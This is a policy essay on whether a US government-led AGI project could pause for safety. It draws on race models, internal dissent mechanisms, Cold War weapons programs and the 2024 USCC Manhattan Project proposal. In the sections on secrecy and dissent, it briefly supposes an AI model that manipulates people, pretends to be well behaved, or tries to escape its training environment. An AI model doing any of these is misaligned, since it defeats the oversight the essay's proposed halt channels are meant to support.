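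A rational state might still go ahead. In an example from the same paper, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds.

The same reasoning can justify a pause. Suppose three more months of safety work would cut the 10% risk to 6%, with a 3% chance that China would get there first in the meantime. The total risk would fall to about 9%, so the pause would be worthwhile. If the chance of China getting there first were 5%, the total would be about 11% and the United States would not pause, so a small change in the estimate of China's progress can reverse the decision.

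Katzke and Futerman's remaining worry is concentrated power. An AI system that could overpower foreign militaries would give the few people in charge of it enormous power at home and make a coup much easier. Aschenbrenner thinks private control would be worse, because constitutional checks on the use of force have lasted for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. Concentrated power could make a pause easier or harder. One leader could order a halt that no domestic competitor could ignore. But as Forethought notes, a merger would leave fewer experts outside the project who could expose bad practice. That would also leave fewer experts who could press for a halt the leader didn't want.

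### How China might respond

China's response would depend partly on whether it is already racing. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China doesn't obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks US-associated actors almost entirely constructed and promoted the story that China is racing. They also note that the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has allowed some sales of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to China.

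If this is right, officials could start a race by creating a US project to win it. Barnett and Scher expect a national project to alarm other countries and perhaps spur China to race or to threaten sabotage. They think a lighter approach, in which companies stay in charge and the government mainly adds security requirements, would look more like business as usual. The risk of provoking other countries is a serious drawback of a national project, but its size is hard to judge. Public statements are weak evidence about a secret program, and US intelligence agencies may know things that outside researchers don't.

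China might also want to speed up but be unable to. Forethought mentions a shortage of computing power as one reason its best guess could be wrong. In that case, a merger would lengthen the US lead and might reduce racing. China would then find its other options more attractive, including sabotage as well as negotiation.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about negotiation because they see the race as a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1. A side that races alone gets 2, and the side left behind gets 0. If p is the probability that the other side will hold back, then restraint pays when

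10p > 2p + (1 − p)

This holds when p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so even rather poor verification could support an agreement.

That result depends heavily on valuing being left behind at 0, only slightly worse than mutual racing. If officials value being left behind at −50, they need to be about 86% sure that the other side will hold back. Officials who had founded a project because of the dangers of losing would probably choose a value closer to −50 than to 0. A national project could therefore make an agreement harder to reach even if inspectors could monitor compliance fairly well.

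Katzke and Futerman think governments could monitor a ban on building superintelligence, because the largest training runs need data centers that satellites can see. They also argue that such a ban would intrude less than a ban on military AI, since ordinary economic activity doesn't yet depend on superintelligence. They concede that monitoring would get harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use far fewer chips.

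A project that included China would avoid much of this problem. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores governments developing AGI together, but Forethought doesn't currently plan to continue most of that work.

### Bureaucracy as an accidental pause

A state project might be slow even if its leaders wanted to move fast. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be late and clumsy, and mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's belief that slow government action delayed the American atomic bomb by at least a year. Forethought also expects a merged project to be more bureaucratic, and Barnett and Scher list bureaucracy among the reasons a project might race less.

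Bureaucratic delay would be a poor substitute for a pause because it uses up the lead whenever it occurs. Much of it would probably come at the start, when the project was merging companies, vetting staff and moving them to secure sites. An eight-month lead that shrank by six months during the reorganization would leave two months for a pause near the end, when the models are most informative. A year's delay would put the United States four months behind. Bureaucracy would also slow the safety researchers, unless the project exempted them.

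The delay might not last, either. Situational Awareness cites the US response to COVID-19 in March 2020, when the country shut down and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars within weeks. A frightened government might bypass procedures in the same way during an AI race, and safety procedures could be among the first it drops. If the procedures stayed in place, they might slow a decision to stop as much as a decision to proceed.

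### Secrecy and internal warnings

The security measures that protect a project's lead can also make it harder to warn that the project is dangerous. A worried researcher at a company can resign, speak to the press or join a competitor. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the researcher would be constantly monitored and less free to leave, and would have no domestic competitor to join.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a centralized project is a good idea, but describes how one could keep warnings from being held up. Any member of the technical staff could tell a designated contact to halt a training run. The contact would not interact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who called the halt might have to justify it to the project's compliance and risk-monitoring teams within an hour. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people,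 and a board would have the final say. Toyota similarly lets any worker on a production line stop it. A spy could misuse this power to delay the project, but couldn't keep it stopped for long without senior approval.

Governments can move urgent warnings quickly if they prepare. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a US system for critical intelligence, set up in 1959, that in its first year cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. A similar system might work well for a clear emergency, such as a model trying to escape from its training environment.

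It would be less useful in a dispute over whether a model that seems well behaved is only pretending. For such technical disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews an employee's dissent. A surrogate could present the case for someone who wanted to stay anonymous.

Existing legal protections for dissent may not be enough. Employees at some agencies have suffered retaliation for using dissent channels, and the US Office of Special Counsel describes the legal protection for using them as "untested". The law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but an AI researcher may be unable to prove such a danger in advance. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make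 a catastrophe less likely. Congress would have to change the law to do this, and a project started in a hurry might begin before it did.

Rendall and colleagues worry that a race would encourage secrecy and so prevent a proper public debate. But a project can protect its weights and methods without hiding that it has found a danger. In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a US pause, the government would tell China that it had stopped, ideally give it verifiable evidence of the dangerous capabilities, and seek a treaty. Complete secrecy would rule this out, so agencies used to keeping secrets would need to decide in advance what they were willing to reveal.

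### Stopping a project that began as a race

Aschenbrenner hopes the United States could give up part of a "healthy lead" for safety when necessary. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes the government would want to. They note that the Trump administration has said it intends to pursue "global AI dominance", and think it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Forethought argues more generally that if beating China is part of the reason for a project, slowing down at the crucial time may be politically harder even with a larger lead.

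In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. Their prediction fits the models in which a state that greatly fears defeat takes few precautions.

Fear can also distort estimates of the lead. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment" and American technology stocks fell sharply. Hastings-Woodhouse cites later analysis suggesting that simply extrapolating existing trends could have predicted the model's performance. People building AGI for the government would have a reason to exaggerate China's progress, because it would justify going faster. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a separate body to track that progress.

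A government-led project would have one clear advantage in stopping, because it could set a single standard for when to pause without worrying that a less careful domestic competitor would overtake it. Companies do worry about this. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A national project could still use competition with China as an excuse to do the same.

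To make that harder, Hastings-Woodhouse would require the project to stop at set points unless a supermajority of the board approved a safety case, which is a structured argument from the technical staff, backed by evidence, that continuing was safe. These points would come before and after a model's main training, before the project used the model internally, and before it gave the model new permissions. If the board had five members and needed a two-thirds majority, two members could stop the project. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone will be able to write a convincing safety case for very advanced models before developers can train them. If that is right, following the rules would make pauses likely.

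The board would consist of technical experts under civilian leadership, and Congress would give it the power to make binding decisions. One of its closest precedents, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, is weaker. It oversees the safety of nuclear weapons facilities, but the Energy Department can reject its recommendations. With binding powers, a few experts could hold up a project that the president might consider vital to winning a race. There is some precedent for this, since Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission binding powers over civilian reactors, but delaying a power plant doesn't help a foreign rival.

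A pause may also need to last longer than any lead allows. Barnett and Scher think some safety problems could take years or decades to solve, and that a race would make it very difficult to stop for long enough. They would prefer the project to give up on building superintelligence and help to enforce a worldwide halt. A national project would make a halt easier in some ways, because there would be fewer domestic developers to stop, and the same security, export controls and intelligence on foreign data centers would help to enforce it.

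Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to keep the option of abandoning the race, and recommends a separate program to develop ways of verifying an international agreement. A national laboratory could run this program outside the project's secret core, perhaps with other countries. Hastings-Woodhouse cites one proposal for devices that would prevent AI chips from doing forbidden work. Convincing prototypes might take about 18 months of concerted effort. That is more than twice the eight-month lead in the earlier example, so a government that began this work only after pausing would probably run out of time.

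Even with these tools, the project's leaders might have to give up power, as Barnett and Scher point out. Stopping would probably be easier if they had said from the beginning that the lead was meant to allow time for safety. If they had promised only to reach AGI before China, they would need to convince Congress and the public that the danger they had found was worse than the one they had warned about.

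## What nuclear and biological weapons programs did when given reasons to stop

Weapons programs provide the nearest evidence of how a government-led AI project would respond to a reason to stop. Four American cases are documented well enough to show who wanted to stop, who didn't, and what happened.

| Program | Reason to stop | Decision | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1944–45 | Germany was nowhere near a bomb | Continue | None |
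| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Scientific advisers thought it dangerous and unnecessary | Go ahead | None |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Fallout, and hopes for a treaty | Suspend test explosions | 34 months |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Little military value to the United States | Give them up | Permanent so far |

### The atomic bomb after Germany dropped out

The United States started the Manhattan Project, its wartime program to build an atomic bomb, largely because it feared that Germany would get one first. In November 1944, Alsos, an American scientific intelligence mission, found papers in Strasbourg showing that German scientists had made little progress. Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb. The United States was therefore far ahead. The Soviet Union, the next country to succeed, tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test.

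The United States did not use that lead to pause. It tested a bomb in July 1945, less than eight months after the discovery in Strasbourg, and bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, testified in 1954 that its scientists had never worked harder to speed up the project than after Germany surrendered.

No senior official seems to have proposed stopping. One reason may be that the project's military director, General Leslie Groves, already had another rival in mind, the Soviet Union. In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this some forty years later, but Groves himself told a government hearing in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as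 the enemy almost from the time he took charge.

Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler and left on Christmas Eve 1944. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History calls him the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons (*Joseph Rotblat's Interview*). Among colleagues who shared his original motive, he found that the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or worried about their careers. He thought most of the scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

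Secrecy also kept Rotblat's example from spreading. The laboratory's intelligence chief had a thick file accusing him of spying. When Rotblat refuted it, the chief conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The agreed story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Any scientists who shared his doubts had no way of learning that a colleague had acted on them.

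The Manhattan Project is good evidence that a project can outlive its original justification. It is weaker evidence about a peacetime race, because the war with Japan gave officials a reason to hurry that was unrelated to a rival's bomb. Several scientists objected in the summer of 1945, but mainly to using the bomb on cities without warning.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

President Truman announced on September 23, 1949 that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. In response, some scientists and officials urged a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. The weapon would use an atomic bomb to ignite heavy hydrogen and might be 1,000 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

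The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran nuclear weapons development, asked its scientific advisers about the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. All eight members present nevertheless opposed an all-out effort. Six wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to not building it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States would probably detect a test if another country broke the pledge.

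The committee objected to the Super specifically, and in the same report it asked for more tactical nuclear weapons. It considered the Super a potential weapon of genocide that would add little to American security. It argued that if the Soviets used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

Three of the five commissioners, including the chairman, David Lilienthal, advised Truman not to develop the hydrogen bomb "at this time", according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). Henry Smyth, one of the three, argued that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. The other two, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about arms control and build the bomb if that failed.

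Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, soon went further and recommended development at the highest priority, provided the Defense and State departments agreed. He doubted that the Soviet government would believe an American renunciation. He also answered Smyth, arguing that reversing a public renunciation during a crisis might look like a declaration of hostile intent. Similarly, a government that announced an AI pause and later restarted might alarm its rival more than if it had never stopped.

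The military took a fairly moderate position on the hydrogen bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote in November that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, and that American restraint wouldn't prevent others from building it. But Hewlett and Duncan report in *Atomic Shield*, the Atomic Energy Commission's official history, that in January 1950 the chiefs saw no need for a crash program. They wanted to determine whether the bomb was feasible, study how to deliver it and do some production planning.

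Several civilians were more insistent. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, told Truman that catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets got the Super first. The physicist Edward Teller, the Super's leading advocate, lobbied members of Congress. He put the chance of success above 50%, but admitted that all the work so far was theoretical. Defense Secretary Louis Johnson pressed for a quick decision.

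None of the advocates had a careful estimate of the superbomb's military value. Paul Fine, a member of the commission's staff, calculated that unless superbombs were very large, they would destroy little more area than atomic bombs made with the same materials and facilities. John Manley, who worked for the advisory committee, complained that the military had seen no need for such a weapon before the Soviet test and still wouldn't say how valuable it would be. The chiefs wrote a reply to the committee's report, but when Lilienthal asked to show it to the committee, he learned that Truman considered it confidential advice, so the scientists who had argued for restraint never had the chance to answer it.

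Truman left the recommendation to Lilienthal, Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. Acheson's staff had drafted one that called for finding out whether the bomb would work and putting off any decision about producing it. Johnson had the production clause removed. It would have given the government a fixed point at which to reconsider, much like the ones Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for an AGI project. The three men took the recommendation to Truman on January 31, 1950, in a meeting that lasted less than ten minutes. When Lilienthal tried to explain his doubts, Truman interrupted to say that public excitement now left him no choice.

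In a mildly worded public order, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) directed the commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Two days later the commissioners learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos during the war, was a Soviet spy. Military analysts concluded that what Fuchs knew could have helped the Soviets considerably. The chiefs, who had seen no need for a crash program in January, now joined Johnson in recommending an all-out one. On March 10 Truman told the commission to prepare to produce the materials in quantity, even though his advisers said there was no way to speed up the essential tests.

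Work at Los Alamos continued during the three months of argument, and Smyth told Congress in January that the debate had not seriously delayed it.

### What holding back would have cost

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. The United States tested its first true superbomb in November 1952 and the Soviet Union in November 1955, an American lead of about three years.

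In York's worst plausible case, the Soviets go ahead as they did, and the United States starts a crash program only in August 1953, after the Soviets test a smaller bomb that gets part of its energy from hydrogen fuel. York estimates that the United States would then have tested a superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956. A pause of about three and a half years would therefore have left it between two months ahead and five months behind. York thinks a few months' difference either way would hardly have mattered, because turning a prototype into a large arsenal takes years and the United States had more factories. The United States also had a 500-kiloton atomic bomb.

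York thinks the Soviets would more likely have taken until 1957 or 1958, because the American test of 1952 showed them that a better design existed and its fallout may have contained clues to how it worked. Soviet scientists later said they learned nothing useful from the fallout, which weakens the fallout part of his argument. Andrei Sakharov, one of the designers of the Soviet bomb, wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. That supports what the Joint Chiefs said about unilateral restraint, but York's worst case already assumes the Soviets wouldn't reciprocate.

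York's argument relies on knowing how the race ended, which Truman's advisers could not have known. They had just seen the Soviets build an atomic bomb sooner than most officials expected, and then learned of Fuchs's spying. They thought the United States might have no lead, although it was three years ahead. A government deciding whether to pause AI development would face the same problem, since it can use only as much of its lead as it believes it has.

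### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere from 1953 to 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). Fallout from one American test in 1954 reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Protests against testing grew around the world. President Eisenhower wanted to halt the tests, partly because he thought doing so would improve America's image.

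Most of the agencies responsible for the weapons disagreed. Strauss, who by then chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials argued that the United States needed tests to stay ahead. Strauss's successor, John McCone, also opposed a halt. Teller argued that the Soviets could cheat with small or underground tests, as Time's *The Atom* recounts. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supported a halt, as did the President's Science Advisory Committee, which had gained influence after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had opposed the hydrogen bomb, led a presidential study that found it technically feasible to detect Soviet tests.

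A working group of the National Security Council set out the technical requirements in 1958. It wanted about 70 monitoring stations in the Soviet Union and China, inspection teams with immediate access to suspicious sites, and the right to fly over parts of both countries. The full network would take about two years to build. The CIA's representative thought far fewer stations would do, because the Soviets would give up any significant program of secret tests if they ran a high risk of getting caught.

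The group couldn't agree whether a halt would leave the United States better or worse off militarily. It expected the country to be ahead in nearly every weight class of warhead by the end of 1958 and the Soviets to improve faster than the Americans if testing continued, so a halt could have preserved the American lead. Eisenhower had made a similar argument in 1956, when he told Strauss that the United States could accept a test ban because its weapons were superior, according to the notes to Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. But the group also thought that American missiles needed lighter warheads than Soviet ones did, which was a reason to keep testing.

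The Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt to nuclear testing in March 1958. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 control posts could detect most tests, including about 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Eisenhower then offered to suspend testing for a year from October 31 if the Soviets and the British did the same. All three countries hurried through more tests in September and October. In 1959 Eisenhower extended the suspension by two months, overruling the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, as Time reported. The United States then declared itself free to resume testing but didn't. The moratorium lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961.

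Those 34 months are the longest pause in the three nuclear cases, but the pause covered only test explosions. Both countries could still design and produce weapons, and the American stockpile more than doubled between 1958 and 1961. An AI agreement that banned large training runs but let companies keep selling and improving their existing models would be similarly narrow.

The working group had warned that the weapons laboratories would decline, and that how quickly would depend on how long the halt lasted and whether the staff believed it was permanent. Livermore did cut the staff working directly on tests from 350 to about 150. Even so, Kennedy resumed underground testing within two weeks of the Soviet Union resuming its tests, but he waited until the following spring to test in the atmosphere.

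Verification didn't prevent the moratorium's collapse, because the Soviets quit openly. American intelligence had predicted, in an estimate the working group cited, that if the Soviets badly needed to test and were likely to get caught cheating, they would probably denounce the moratorium and blame the West. Burr and Montford note that Khrushchev was under pressure from his own military and that the break came during a crisis over Berlin. The two superpowers then tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, a much faster rate than before the moratorium.

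Negotiators had meanwhile failed to agree on a permanent ban. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites and at first asked for 20 visits a year. By early 1963 Kennedy would have considered five or six, but the Soviets offered only two or three. Some of the American caution came from new data, which turned out to be misleading, suggesting that underground tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have found out how weak the Soviet Union was. A country that is behind in AI might refuse inspections for the same reason, even if it did not intend to cheat.

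The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where they were easier to detect, but allowed them underground. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought the United States would be in more danger without a test ban than with one. The Joint Chiefs believed that superiority required testing in every environment. Their opposition would have doomed the treaty in the Senate, so the administration met their conditions on further testing and better monitoring. The fallout from superpower tests largely ended, but underground testing became routine and the development of new weapons continued.

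### The end of the American biological weapons program

By 1969 the United States had been developing biological weapons for more than 25 years and had a stockpile that included anthrax. Both biological and chemical weapons were becoming a political problem. In March 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an Army proving ground in Utah after a nerve gas test, and members of Congress had started asking questions. In April 1969 Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defense secretary, asked the White House to review policy on both kinds of weapon.

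The review divided the security establishment. Laird supported giving up the offensive biological program and keeping research on defenses such as vaccines. He may also have hoped this would protect chemical weapons, which the military valued more, from a hostile Congress. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of retaliating with biological weapons. A panel of the president's science advisers favored giving them up, as did Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser.

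Biological weapons had few strong supporters because commanders had little use for them. The weapons took days to work, depended on the weather and might infect the attacker's own troops. The United States could also threaten nuclear retaliation for a biological attack. William Safire, a speechwriter for Nixon, remembered him saying that the country would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

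Large trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that biological weapons could be effective, with aircraft spreading them over wide areas. Meselson argued that a cheap way to kill large numbers of people would mainly help countries without nuclear weapons, so the United States had an interest in discouraging everyone from developing it.

Nixon renounced biological weapons on November 25, 1969, and extended the decision to toxins three months later. The military had destroyed its stocks by early 1973, but a Senate investigation found in 1975 that CIA officials had kept a small amount of shellfish toxin in defiance of the order. The United States has not restarted the offensive program.

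The Soviet Union, unlike the United States, secretly expanded its biological weapons program after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the weapons but provided for no inspections. It did so partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization. At its height the program employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the United States had really given up its program.

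American restraint therefore did nothing to limit the Soviet biological weapons program. The restraint lasted through years when US officials strongly suspected the Soviets of cheating, because those officials didn't think the United States needed biological weapons to deter a biological attack.

### Why officials accepted some halts and rejected others

Perceived usefulness distinguishes the programs that stopped from those that continued better than any other factor, but it depends on who is judging. The advisory committee in 1949 and the supporters of renunciation in 1969 made much the same argument, that the United States could rely on its existing nuclear weapons. The argument failed in 1950, soon after the Soviet test and the communist victory in China, when the defense secretary opposed it. It succeeded in 1969, when the defense secretary supported it and there had been no comparable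 recent shock. Supporters of a pause on AI would probably have to overcome the view that prevailed in 1950, since officials expect AI to be useful for almost everything they do.

Verification matters more when a weapon seems useful. The United States gave up biological weapons with no way to detect cheating, but a permanent nuclear test ban failed over a difference of a few inspections a year. Being able to detect a violation wasn't enough to persuade the United States to forgo the superbomb, either. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission believed that it could detect the first Soviet test, but its critics worried more about how far behind the United States would be by then. For AI, a monitoring system would need to give warning early enough for the country that had paused to catch up.

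Civilian control explains less, since civilians in Congress, the Defense Department and the commission pushed harder for the hydrogen bomb than the Joint Chiefs did in January 1950. But Eisenhower used his authority to impose a halt that the responsible agencies opposed, and scientists outside those agencies advised him on whether it was workable. Nixon had similar advice. Truman also had it but rejected it, so independent advisers seem to help only a president who already wants to stop or could be persuaded to.

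Fear of what a rival might be doing had a more consistent effect. The Soviet test in 1949 started the campaign for the Super, and the news that Fuchs was a spy turned a cautious program into an urgent one within weeks. If these cases are typical, a pause on AI would be at serious risk whenever a rival released an impressive model or the government discovered that someone had stolen weights.

### What the cases can't settle

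Four cases are too few to estimate how often governments stop. They also aren't independent, because Oppenheimer, Strauss, Teller, Rabi and Bethe appear in more than one of them. All four took place in one country, during a war or a long rivalry with another great power. Other countries have gone further. Sweden abandoned its work toward a nuclear weapon in the 1960s and South Africa dismantled a small arsenal around 1990, though neither was in a race like the one between the superpowers.

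The most important gap in this evidence is that the state controlled the program in every case. The cases show that security officials sometimes stop and often don't, but not whether private companies in the same position would have paused for longer.

AI is harder for a government to halt because private companies fund most of its development. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, calculated that the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of GDP at its peak, or about $80 billion a year in the 2020 American economy. They thought the private sector could not afford an AGI project on that scale. American technology companies now spend several times that much each year on data centers. Nixon could end the biological weapons program because the government was its only customer. If a president withdrew every federal AI contract, the companies would still have most of their revenue.

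A halt in AI development is also harder to check. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and often releases radioactive material, while a training run can look much like any other work in a data center. Leads in AI are likely to be shorter, too. The nuclear leads lasted three or four years, so a country that delayed for six months would still have been well ahead. If the lead in AI is under a year, the same delay could use up most of it.

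Levin and Maas expect governments to become less cooperative once they see a clear engineering route to AGI, because a large enough effort could then win quickly. The hydrogen bomb doesn't fit this very well. Truman approved work on it a year before Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design. Fear of losing was enough for him to go ahead without a clear route, so the change Levin and Maas predict could come earlier than they suggest.

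Private development has an advantage for people who want a pause, since company researchers can speak out in a way Rotblat couldn't. The danger is also different. Officials in 1950 could assume that a hydrogen bomb would stay in storage until a president ordered its use, so they worried most about the rival's bomb. But an AI system that its developers can't control would threaten the country that built it, so security officials who believe that warning have a selfish reason for caution that their predecessors lacked.

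## The 2024 commission proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI as the first of its 32 recommendations to Congress. The proposal shows what one group of official advisers wanted when they saw AGI as a contest between states, and whether they left any room for stopping.

Congress created the commission in October 2000, in that year's defense bill, to monitor how the economic relationship with China affects national security. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its 12 members. The commission holds hearings, receives classified briefings and sends Congress a report each year. It can't fund a program or issue a rule, and Congress can ignore its advice. Its members can still become influential in other roles. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who spoke most forcefully about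 a race to AGI, later became an under secretary of state in the Trump administration.

### What the commission asked for

The proposal takes up only a few lines of the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved. They wanted Congress to set up and pay for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They suggested two specific steps:

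- Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, along with the money to pay for them.
- Congress would tell the defense secretary to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, which would move orders for them ahead of almost all others.

The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, then added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second threshold is higher, and a program aiming for the first might finish years sooner, so the program's managers would need to know which one they had promised to reach. An unclear goal also makes it harder to decide when to stop and check whether it's safe to continue.

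The recommendation doesn't specify a cost or who would run the program, although the defense secretary would grant the priority rating. When Axios (2025) asked what the project would involve, commissioner Michael Kuiken said it would have to use contracts with AI companies and that "we sort of left that to the executive branch." He thought everyone was heading toward AGI and considered it critical for the United States to get there first.

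The commissioners also attached no safety conditions. They didn't mention testing, alignment or the possibility of losing control of an AGI, and they made no provision for a pause. They did address consumer safety in the same list, where they asked Congress to let the Consumer Product Safety Commission order recalls of hazardous Chinese goods when the seller doesn't respond.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan, published five months earlier, would at least have let the United States use part of any lead to work on safety. The commission's program has no such purpose. An official who halted it for three months to study a worrying model would be working against the goal Congress had set, and would have to explain the halt to Congress.

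The program would also do little about the problem that keeps companies from pausing on their own. In the earlier example, the leading firm was two months ahead of its nearest domestic rival, and the United States was eight months ahead of China. If government money stretched the lead over China to ten months but went to all the leading American firms equally, the leading firm would still be only two months ahead of its domestic rival, so it couldn't pause alone for any longer than before. To use the other eight months for a pause, the government would need the power to stop every firm at once, which the commission didn't propose.

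Contracts could give the government a limited version of that power. Federal procurement rules include an optional clause that lets the government order a contractor to stop work for up to 90 days, or longer if both agree, usually at the government's expense. If federal contracts paid for most frontier training, officials could use the clause to pause it without a new law. But the clause covers only work under the contract, and AI companies have a lot of private money, so a company could continue any training run it paid for itself.

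Some of the commission's other recommendations would have lengthened the US lead without committing the government to a race, so a government that planned to pause would want them too. The commission called for more experts and enforcement agents at the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, and for a task force under the national security advisor to find ways to limit China's access to advanced technology.

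The commission was much less interested in agreements, which could allow a longer pause than any lead could. It noted that the two governments had agreed in late 2023 to cooperate in a few areas, including AI, but thought China was using the promise of talks on narrow common interests to derail American competition. People who hold that view would probably be suspicious if China proposed a joint pause.

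### The choice of the Manhattan Project as a model

The journalist behind the newsletter *Obsolete*, in a critique published the day the report came out, thought it telling that the commissioners had called for a Manhattan Project rather than an Apollo Project. Kuiken himself brought up Apollo in the Axios interview. The difference matters for a pause because Apollo was a race that included a long safety halt. After a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA flew no crews for more than 20 months while engineers redesigned the spacecraft, but NASA still reached the Moon first.

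For people who want a pause, Apollo is a better precedent than the wartime bomb project, but an imperfect one. NASA stopped crewed flights only after a fatal accident, and it kept flying rockets without crews. The Soviet Union also lost a cosmonaut in April 1967 and stopped crewed flights for about 18 months, so the United States lost less ground by halting than it might have. The astronauts' deaths were also public. A secret project might be able to hide a serious accident with an AI system, and would face less pressure to stop.

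Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who heads the Future of Life Institute, objected to the whole idea and called a race to AGI a "suicide race". He argued that AGI could improve itself very quickly and that no one knows how to control such a system, so building it first would be no advantage. His objection applies whatever China is doing, but only if control is still unsolved when AGI arrives. A program that used much of its lead to work on control might meet the objection, but the commissioners hadn't proposed such a program.

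### The evidence that China was racing

Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that it was critical to take the Chinese extremely seriously. Yet the *Obsolete* critique notes that the 793-page report mentions AGI only a few times, always in passages that recommend an American program. None of those passages presents evidence that China has one. Helberg didn't reply when the journalist asked for comment.

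The commissioners did have evidence that China takes AI very seriously. The USCC found that China was advancing rapidly and investing heavily, with military uses in mind that included autonomous vehicles, decision-making and "cognitive warfare". It described numerous government-led and "ostensibly private" efforts to build advanced models. It also found that the United States was ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. These findings are as consistent with a country that wants a strong AI industry and a modern army as they are with a race to AGI.

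The journalist also found mistakes that suggest no AI specialist had checked the text. The report refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. These mistakes don't show that the recommendation was wrong, but they are a reason not to assume that the commissioners relied on technical expertise they left out of the report.

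The commissioners may have relied on secret information. The commission received classified briefings in 2024 and can put what it learns into a classified annex, so the lack of public evidence counts less against the claim than it would in a university study. Still, Helberg made the claim in public and the commissioners wanted public money for a very large program, so it was reasonable to expect at least some unclassified support.

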